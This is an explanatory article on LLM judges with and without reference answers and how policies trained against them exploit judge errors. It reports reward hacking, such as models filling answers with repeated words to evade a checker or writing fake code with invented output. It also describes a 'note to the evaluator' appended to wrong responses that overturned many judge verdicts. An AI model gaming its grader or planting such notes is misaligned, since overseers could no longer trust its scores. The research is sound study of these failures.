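# How well judge models with and without a reference answer resist reward exploitation

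## What are reference-anchored and unanchored judges, and how is one exploited?

In large language model training, a judge is a language model that grades another model's responses. Developers use judges where human graders would be too slow and a simple program too rigid. Training changes the graded model, called the policy, step by step to earn higher grades. A reference-anchored judge is given a trusted answer, the reference, along with the question and the response. An unanchored judge, which most papers call "reference-free", is given only the question and the response. Both kinds make mistakes, and a policy can drift towards whatever its judge wrongly rewards. This is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking, and it raises the policy's score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure.

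### The training loop

A common form of the loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy receives a question and samples a group of responses, 64 of them in the original experiments. A grader gives each response a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

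Updating the policy's weights makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting model.

Suppose a question asks for the price of a £40 train ticket after it rises by 10% and then falls by 10%. The right answer is £39.60, because the fall applies to the raised price of £44. The policy samples four responses, of which one gives the right answer and three give £40 on the mistaken reasoning that the rise and the fall cancel out. A faultless grader gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the grader also accepts one of the wrong responses, perhaps the most fluent, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because the algorithm calculates advantages from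 the rewards alone, training then reinforces the accepted wrong response as strongly as the right one.

Two other methods put a judge under the same kind of pressure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO for pairs of responses in which a person had marked one as better. The update raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently misranks. A judge can also choose the better response. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sampled four answers per question, had the same model judge them without a reference, and paired an accepted answer with a rejected one for training.

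In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. This involves no training, but a larger N still creates more chances to select a response that the judge overrates.

### What each grader sees

Here is what four kinds of grader receive when the policy answers that the ticket costs £40 because the two changes cancel.

| Grader | Input | Task |
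|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | "£40" and the reference "£39.60" | Compare the two by fixed rules |
| Reference-anchored judge | The question, the full response and "£39.60" | Decide whether the response agrees with the reference |
| Unanchored judge | The question and the full response | Decide whether the response is right |
| Rubric judge | The question, the full response and a list of criteria, such as "applies the fall to the raised price" | Score the response against the criteria |

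An answer checker is an ordinary program that pulls the final answer from an agreed place, often a box, and ignores the argument that led there. DeepSeek used rule-based checks wherever it could when it trained its V3 model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives resistance to manipulation as the reason. But these checks are rigid, and a checker that compares strings may well reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "39.6 pounds".

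A reference-anchored judge sees a reference answer when it grades a response. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function J(q, a*, o), which takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's output and returns YES or NO, for a reward of 1 or 0. The prompt determines how strictly the judge must follow the reference. In *TruthRL* (2025), the judge must take the reference as always correct and give a zero to any prediction that contradicts itself. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge gets the reference only as added context and must still evaluate the entire response. In a looser baseline from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), the judge compares the response with a reference and returns a mark from 1 to 10. These judges use the reference differently, so they probably don't all fail in the same way.

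Judges also differ in how developers make them. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with grading instructions, while a fine-tuned judge has had extra training on examples of grading. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares one of each, both given the reference answer. The prompted judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters. The fine-tuned judge is a tenth of that size and was trained on 160,000 graded examples. Either can return a 0 or 1, or a "soft" reward between the two, taken from the probability of the first word of its verdict.

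Judges also differ in their output. A generative judge writes its verdict as text, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. A discriminative judge, or scalar reward model, is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it. Either design can work with or without a reference. In *VerifyBench* (2025), Yuchen Yan and colleagues define the reward without a reference as a function of the question and the response, and the reward with a reference as a function of the question, the response and the reference.

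An unanchored judge has no reference answer to show whether the ticket costs £39.60 or £40, so it must calculate the price itself or rely on how sound the argument appears. One way to encourage it to calculate is commit-first judging, which requires the judge to write its own answer before it may use the candidate, the response it is grading.

Rubric judges fall somewhere between reference-anchored and unanchored judges. A criterion such as "shows the working" doesn't specify the right answer, while "gives £39.60" includes the reference answer in the rubric.

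Large developers use several of these at once. DeepSeek used rules to grade questions with a fixed answer format, a model to check free-form answers against a known answer, and the same model without a known answer to grade tasks like creative writing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three kinds of reward, used across more than 20 tasks.

### Two meanings of "anchoring"

The literature uses "anchor" in two nearly opposite senses. In psychology, an anchor is a number or opinion that someone has just seen and that biases their own estimate towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses this sense and studies how an earlier score in the prompt shifts a judge's verdict. Other papers use the word for a fixed point of comparison. In *RRC* (2026), "anchor responses" are a small set of answers, and a new response earns reward for each one it beats. *On Cost-Effective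 LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses both senses in adjoining sentences, saying that judges suffer from anchoring effects and that a scored example anchors their scale.

The terminology in Zhou's paper is the most likely to mislead. The paper calls a judge "anchored" when the displayed candidate has influenced its verdict, and that judge has no reference. Its "hidden anchor" is a separate check on the final answer, which the judge never sees. Here, "anchored" always means that the judge's input includes a reference, and "candidate influence" means a displayed candidate's effect on the verdict.

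### False positives, and why optimisation finds them

A grader that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two directions. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Its false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. Together with the policy's accuracy, these two rates fix how often the grader says yes, as in the decomposition that Zhou uses:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

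Training pushes up the left-hand side, the pass rate. The pass rate can rise because the policy answers more questions correctly, as intended, or because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers. On a question the policy cannot solve, it can rise only in the second way. Suppose all four answers to the ticket question are wrong and the judge accepts one of them. That answer gets +1.73, and the policy learns from the question only to write more answers like it. If the judge were faultless, all four rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

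False negatives usually do less harm than false positives. They waste training signal by withholding reward from good responses, but they don't reward bad ones, and a policy can often learn to avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case on arithmetic problems, using a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B evaded the language detector by filling its responses with repeated English words. Both models then got better at arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate checker.

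A grader's error rate matters less than whether the policy can cause the errors. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct. The standard example is a coin flip that reverses some verdicts. The policy cannot influence the coin, so the error rates stay constant throughout training. A systematic error also depends on other features of the question or response, such as a keyword or closeness to the right number. The policy may learn to trigger this kind of error, and the false-positive rate then rises during training. In the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

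In the arithmetic experiments, both models began by solving about a fifth of the problems and reached about 90% when trained with a correct checker. Moderate random noise slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. With a checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving below the level reached with the correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up output, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero.

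A low error rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that a judge will resist exploitation. If a judge's only flaw is that it accepts any wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase, and the policy opens 1% of its wrong answers that way, the false-positive rate is 1%. If training leads the policy to use the phrase in every wrong answer, the rate rises to 100%, even though the judge has not changed. Egashira and colleagues found runs that collapsed completely from a very low initial rate.

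### Three tests of robustness

Researchers test graders in three ways, and much confusion comes from reading the result of one as if it were the result of another.

The test that takes the least work measures a judge's accuracy on fixed responses. The researcher collects questions, reference answers and responses, labels each response right or wrong, and counts how often the judge agrees. *VerifyBench* tests judges that have a reference answer this way. The test gives an accurate error rate for responses like those in the collection. However, a policy's responses stop resembling those as it trains, and a rare flaw in the judge barely affects the average.

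Probing looks for flaws directly by giving the grader responses that are empty or misleading by design, so that any acceptance is a false positive. Zhao and colleagues used ten such probes, among them a blank space, a colon, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A successful probe proves that the grader has a flaw, but not that a policy would ever exploit it. A grader that resists every known probe may also still accept one that nobody has tried. In this case a policy had already exploited the flaw, and the team began looking after a training run collapsed into short openers like "Thought process:".

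The most telling test is to optimise against the grader while tracking quality with a gold check, a more trusted measure that plays no part in the reward. If the grader is being exploited, its score rises while the gold check stays flat or falls. Zhou's gold check is an exact match with the known final answer. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker alongside the faulty one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an early and influential version. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its preferences served to train proxy reward models, most of them far smaller, and the team then optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the curve

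gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from the policy's original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The peak lies at d = α/2β, and selection beyond that point makes the responses worse. Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise. The gold score would then keep rising along with the proxy, only more slowly. It fell instead, so simple noise cannot be the whole explanation, which fits the distinction between random errors and triggerable ones.

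*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. More data allows more optimisation, but only logarithmically. Every proxy in both studies was an unanchored scalar model, so neither study shows how much a reference would help.

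Watching a training run also provides limited evidence, because it covers only one policy, one grader and a certain number of steps. If no exploitation appears, the policy may only have needed more steps to find it. The conclusion is only as reliable as the gold check.

### One right answer, or many

That last limit matters most on open-ended tasks. The ticket question has one answer, which a program can check against the reference, so exact match is a nearly ideal gold check. A request for a poem, or for comfort after a bad day, has many good answers. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes a model for empathetic conversation, points out that no single correct response exists for that task. It used relatively strong responses as references instead, and one of its rewards was the estimated probability that the policy's response was better than the reference. This kind of reference is an example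 to beat, so a response can differ from it in every word and still deserve full marks.

False-positive rates have no clear meaning on tasks without a sharp line between right and wrong. Researchers can still measure the gap between the grader's score and a gold check, but that check has to be human opinion or a stronger model, and either can have weaknesses. An obvious one is a bias towards length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites evidence that both language-model judges and scalar reward models favour longer responses, and any policy can learn to write more.

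## How much more accurate is a judge that sees a reference answer?

On questions with one right answer, showing a judge a correct reference usually removes about half of its errors, and sometimes more. The gain is largest on questions the judge could not have answered itself. Most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of responses, not from policies trained against the judge.

### A reference that the judge wrote itself

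*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) is an early test. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for comparing chatbots, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its main judge. GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was judging had swayed its verdict, an effect called candidate influence.

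In one test, GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions. It judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 trials, and failed a trial if it called a wrong answer correct. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times. Prompting it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, although it often repeated the candidates' mistake in its own working. Giving it a reference answer, called "reference-guided" grading, cut them to 3.

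GPT-4 wrote the reference in that last condition itself, in a separate call that didn't show it the candidates, so the judge gained no outside information. The improvement came from solving the problem without seeing the candidates, an idea that later work on commit-first judging takes further. The test is also very small, and the gap between 6 and 3 is only three verdicts.

With this method, if the judge gets the problem wrong, its mistake becomes the reference. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the GPT-4 references for MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions and found 15 faulty. Some had the wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

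### Judges that know the answer, and judges that don't

Krumdick and colleagues then tested how much a trusted reference improves a judge's accuracy. They recruited finance professionals, who spent about an hour on each of 160 questions, writing both the question and a full worked answer. One question was how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. They also added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references.

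Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. They marked a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded each response with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. Cohen's kappa measures how far a judge agrees with the annotators beyond what luck would produce:

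κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the team could split each judge's results by whether its own answer had been right. These are the kappas for grading one response at a time:

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Self-written reference | Human-written reference |
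|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
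| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge got above 0.18 on the questions it had answered wrongly. For GPT-4o, the human-written reference added 0.13 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.65 on the others. The margins of error are wide, around ±0.14 for GPT-4o on the questions it got wrong, but all five judges show the same pattern. (GPT-4o's 0.81 doesn't mean that it grades best where it knows least. Kappa also depends on how many of the responses are right, and that differs between the rows.)

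On questions a judge had answered wrongly, a reference it wrote itself helped little and sometimes made its judgments worse. When the judges had to pick the right response from a pair, GPT-4o's kappa on those questions was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own reference, and 0.83 with the human-written one.

The human-written reference lowered both the false-positive and the false-negative rate. On average, judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than those of other models. This gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and the human-written reference narrowed it. The bias matters for self-training setups like Zhou's, where one model is both policy and judge, because the judge evaluates only its own responses.

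### What the reference has to get right

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a reference helps simply by giving the judge a well-written example. They swapped in other kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human-written reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had confirmed as correct, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 with a human-written reference that the team had edited to be wrong.

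A reference's correctness matters much more than who wrote it, so a developer can have people check model-written references rather than write new ones. But a reference with a subtle mistake can be worse than none. The altered references led judges to reject many correct responses.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found the same dependence in a different task, where judges check the values that a model fills in when it calls an outside tool. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, the four judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

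Judges don't always follow the reference. Some of Krumdick's judges correctly rejected an altered reference that was wrong, but the same tendency causes errors when the reference is right and the judge is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that grading became much less reliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training.

### Reference or bigger judge?

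Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, compared the effect of the reference with the effect of the judge's size. ExpRL is a training method in which a judge compares the policy's reasoning with a hidden reference solution and gives it a score from 1 to 5. In a side experiment, the team held the responses fixed and changed only the judge and the reference. They reported a misplacement rate:

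misplacement rate = (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) ÷ 2

A wrong response counts as a false positive if it scores 4 or 5, and a right one as a false negative if it scores 3 or less. A judge that accepts everything gets 50%, as does one that rejects everything or flips a coin. Here are the rates in percent, where "wrong" means the reference solution to a different problem:

| Judge | Maths: correct reference | Maths: none | Maths: wrong | Open-ended science: correct reference | Open-ended science: none | Open-ended science: wrong |
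|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.6 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.8 | 39.2 | 50.4 | 11.4 | 25.2 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8 | 36.0 | 52.6 | 19.1 | 37.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 36.4 |

The smallest judge performed at about chance whatever it was shown, so a judge needs some ability before it can use a reference. Above that size, having a reference reduced error far more than adding parameters did. On maths, the 4B judge with a reference had less than half the error of the 14B judge without one. Going from 4B to 14B without a reference improved accuracy by less than one point. The result was similar on multiple-choice science questions, where the 4B judge's error was 14.0% with the correct reference and 37.5% without one.

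The 50.4% for a wrong reference probably comes from the judge following its prompt rather than guessing at random. The prompt asks how likely the response's reasoning is to lead to the exact reference solution. When that solution belongs to another problem, a judge that follows the prompt will reject every response. Its false-positive rate is then 0% and its false-negative rate 100%, which average to 50%. The paper gives only the average, which isn't enough to confirm this explanation. The difference in prompts would explain why an unrelated reference did no harm in *No Free Labels*, where the prompt asked whether the response was correct.

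In the science column, "open-ended" means that the policy writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a list. The researchers could still label each response right or wrong, so the task is much closer to the train-ticket question than to a request for a poem. As in maths, a reference helps because it supplies a fact or result that the judge would otherwise have to know. The wrong reference did less damage here than in maths, perhaps because a passage on an unrelated topic is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a stray number. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

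Coding was the exception. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 4B judge's misplacement rate was 9.7% with the correct reference, 8.2% with none and 10.0% with a wrong one. Xiang and colleagues think the judge mostly traced the program on example inputs and outputs and made little use of the reference. They also note that two correct programs can look very different, so a mismatch with the reference is weak evidence of an error. This fits the finance results. The reference made little difference because the judge already had a good way to check the answer. The team tested only one judge on coding, so the result may not hold for other judges or harder programs.

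### Without a reference, judges are too generous

Judges without a reference answer err mostly by accepting wrong answers. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this tendency in three languages. They first checked each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then varied whether the prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings.

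That 85% is the largest effect the paper reports, and a reversed verdict isn't necessarily a better one. In a subset checked against human annotations, the changed verdicts generally matched the human ones. The paper recommends testing a judge on a sample with references before relying on it without them.

One possible cause is that most responses look good in isolation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) offers this explanation after finding that 12 judge models' ratings of single responses to 5,000 prompts bunched near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. For example, a fluent argument for £40 can look right to a judge that doesn't see the reference answer of £39.60. In training, such leniency does more harm than excessive strictness.

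Judges that rely on references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), however, reports a large gain from showing the judge a reference. On 500 pairs of answers, balanced accuracy (100% minus the misplacement rate) rose from 64.5% to 91.9%. Giving the judge relevant background knowledge instead raised it to 85.2%, so most of the gain was possible without the reference.

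The correct answers in that test repeated the reference, so part of the reference's advantage came from letting the judge match text. This would not work as well on answers in different words. The paper also tested references on summaries, where many versions are acceptable. With a reference, the judge seemed to fault more of the correct sentences, but the effect was weak and depended on the scoring method.

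### Do strong judges still need one?

Most of the judges above are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) includes some much stronger ones. In JudgeBench, one of its tests, a judge has to pick the correct response from a pair. With reasoning and no reference, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 94.7% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 93.1%. GPT-5.6 got 84.4% without reasoning.

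The study's main subjects were 14 "decision models", cheap judges that return a probability for each verdict without writing any text. Without a reference answer, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. When GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question and the decision models checked whether each response agreed with it, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about level with the reasoning judges. With the reference answer, they graded responses one at a time instead of in pairs, but that alone can't explain the gain, because they also graded responses separately with a checklist prompt and showed no similar improvement.

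Reasoning and references seem to be partly interchangeable. Each gives the judge an answer to compare the response with, but a reference is much cheaper. For choosing the best of 16 responses, one GPT-5.6 reference plus 16 calls to the decision model Jev cost about half a cent per question, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost about eight cents. Their accuracies were statistically indistinguishable.

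Model-written references also lower accuracy in some cases. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses, the four strongest decision models all did worse with the reference. DReX-Max, the best of them, fell from 87.0% to 81.8%. The ten weaker models improved, some by more than ten points. RewardBench 2 covers more than factual correctness, so agreement with a short reference answer is probably too narrow a test for some of its questions, and a strong judge loses more by switching to that test.

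A frontier judge that can solve the question may therefore gain little from a reference. But developers often want to train on problems at the edge of what current models can do. On those problems, even a frontier judge may benefit from a reference, as GPT-4o did on the finance questions it got wrong.

### What accuracy leaves open

An average error rate doesn't show how often a judge accepts wrong responses, which matters most under optimisation. The 4B judge's 17.8% error rate on maths could mean that it accepts 2% of wrong responses and rejects about 34% of right ones, which would slow training down. It could also mean the reverse, in which case the judge would reward about a third of the policy's mistakes from the first step.

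Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a judge resists text written to influence it. Subramanian appended a "note to the evaluator" to the wrong response in each pair. The note overturned 49.0% of the correct verdicts of Mercury-Decide, one of the most accurate decision models. Microsoft Decision-1 was five points less accurate on JudgeBench, but the note overturned only 3.4% of its correct verdicts. The judges had no reference answer in this test, so it is unclear how much a reference would have protected them.

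*VerifyBench* comes closest to linking a judge's accuracy with training. As in the other studies, its judges became less accurate when Yan and colleagues removed the reference from the prompt. The team also used judges of different accuracy to filter sampled solutions, then fine-tuned a model on the solutions each judge accepted. Filtering with more accurate judges produced better models. But the model that generated the solutions was not trained on the judge's verdicts, so it could not learn to exploit the judge's errors. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking among the things they did not test.

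## What happens when a model is trained against a judge with no reference?

A judge with no reference answer can give a policy higher and higher scores while the policy gets no better at the task. In some experiments this happens from the start of training. In others the policy improves first, sometimes a great deal, and then gets worse while its reward keeps rising. The risk is greatest when the policy is often wrong and the judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

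### A model that marks its own answers

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In the main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 questions, then scored each answer, along with its short working, from 0 to 1 and accepted those that scored 0.5 or more. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The gold check covered 1,319 test questions.

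Qwen3-4B normally solves most GSM8K problems easily. Zhou made them harder by switching off the model's reasoning mode and asking for only a brief trace and a final answer. Accuracy dropped to about 21%, so the model was in effect working on problems at the edge of its ability.

Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. During three more rounds of training, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

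Even before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers. It could solve about 93% of the questions on its own, an ability that Zhou's commit-first remedy relies on. But when judging, it had at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, for its whole reply, which left little room for calculations.

### How large the gap can get

The pass-rate formula from the first section shows where the gap between pass rate and accuracy comes from. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

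gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The gap is at most 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false-negative rate can't fall below 0. It can be as large as 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but at most 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

Zhou gives full error rates for one of the three runs, called seed 0. Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was

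0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

After training, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones. With the average final accuracy of 20.2%, the gap becomes

0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72

That implies a pass rate of about 92% for seed 0. The headline figure of 94% is the mean of three runs, and seed 0 was the mildest of them.

About 51 points of the final 74-point gap therefore existed before any training, and self-play added a little over 20. The full gap is a fair measure of how misleading the judge's scores had become, but it overstates how much of that was due to training.

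Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but at any one moment it is true by arithmetic, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. It is a real prediction only if training leaves accuracy unchanged. In that case, the gap can't exceed the share of questions the policy got wrong at the start, which was 79% here.

### What the judge's reward contributed

The inflation came from optimising against the judge rather than from DPO itself. When Zhou used the judge's verdict as the reward, the judge's pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't change. When Zhou kept the method and the data but used an exact match with the known answer as the reward, the pass rate stayed flat and accuracy rose by 3 points.

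The judge might also have become more lenient, since training was changing the model that did the judging. Zhou tested this by freezing the original judge and having it grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B and from 60% to 89% for the 14B. The policy made about as many mistakes as before, but they had become more convincing. They were also tidy apart from the arithmetic and shorter on average, so the judge wasn't simply favoring longer answers.

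### Other judges accept the same errors

If the policy had learned only the quirks of one judge, a second judge would catch the errors. Zhou had four other models, not used in training, judge the seed 0 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted before and after the policy was trained. The figures for right answers are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers: before | Wrong answers: after | Right answers: before | Right answers: after |
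|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 63.8 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. The increase was smallest for Llama, at 9 points, but Llama also began to reject more right answers. It nearly lost its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and only about half of that loss came from wrong answers that it accepted. The larger Qwen judges did better than the 4B one, though the 14B judge still accepted three in four wrong answers.

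Training the Qwen policy against a different judge, a Llama model, didn't solve the problem either. The final gap was still about 40 points.

### Why a panel of judges doesn't help much

The last row of the table shows a strict panel, which accepts an answer only if all three members accept it. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama did alone.

Zhou explains this with a shared signal. If each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and the judges roughly agree on what looks plausible, they tend to wrongly accept the same answers. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 12.5%. With the shared signal,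 all three accept 36.5%, nearly all of them convincing. If training makes every wrong answer convincing, that figure rises to 72.9%.

Under these assumptions, a unanimous panel's false-positive rate is at least as high as the product of its members' rates. Majority votes and averages have the same problem, because a panel accepts any answer that all its members accept under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. Training pushes the policy towards those answers.

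The measurements fit the argument, but shared mistakes explain only part of the panel's failure. The panel failed mainly because two of its three judges accepted over 90% of wrong answers. Multiplying the three judges' acceptance rates for wrong answers gives 47%, so the panel would have failed almost as badly even if the judges' errors had been fully independent.

Zhou ran a better test by using the panel itself as the reward. Training against all three judges raised the share of wrong answers that they all accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. It also raised the share accepted by a fourth judge, a Qwen3-14B model that played no part in the reward, from 56% to 85%.

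Other work finds that judges share mistakes even when nobody is optimising against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about how one sentence bears on another, such as whether the first implies the second. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors on the main dataset was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

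effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

On that dataset the panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points, and on two others it did worse than its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A panel of the strongest available judges may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

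### The same thing without training

In a best-of-N test, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and then judge them itself to select one. Hidden tests showed whether each program worked. The judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true success rate with one program per problem and 59 points above it with sixteen, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. When a Qwen3-8B judge chose from the same programs, the final gap was 38 points.

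The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered a lot. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B rejected so many working programs that its pass rate was 11 points below the true success rate. With a more lenient prompt, its pass rate on the same programs was 72 points above the true success rate.

Much stronger models can show the same pattern. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to write short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge them. The search ran for twelve rounds of eight programs, and the best two in each round seeded the next. Half of a program's score came from tests available to the search, and half came from the judge.

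One task was to merge overlapping number ranges. In one run, 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests, and in another run 93 of 96 did. The winning program also merged ranges with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. No visible test exposed the mistake.

This was the worst of four tasks. On a second task, 37 and 41 programs scored well but failed, though the search still ended with correct code. On the other two, the programs were correct from the first round onward. Even on the worst task, the gap was present in round one, so the search started with a common mistake rather than discovering a rare flaw in the judge. The mistake persisted because the judge's scores didn't penalize it.

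### Exploitation doesn't happen in every run

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in random seed. In three runs, the pass rate jumped from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, accuracy stayed near 24%, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and the false-positive rate didn't rise.

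The exploited runs also produced longer answers, whereas Qwen's answers got shorter, so answer length is not a reliable warning sign. A developer who ran this experiment once would have had a 40% chance of seeing no problem. Zhou treats the two unaffected runs as evidence that DPO doesn't always lead a model to the judge's weakness, though those runs lasted only two rounds.

A Llama-3.1-8B policy that judged its own answers showed a weaker version of the effect. Before training, it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, which left fewer false positives for training to reinforce.

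### When the policy is already accurate

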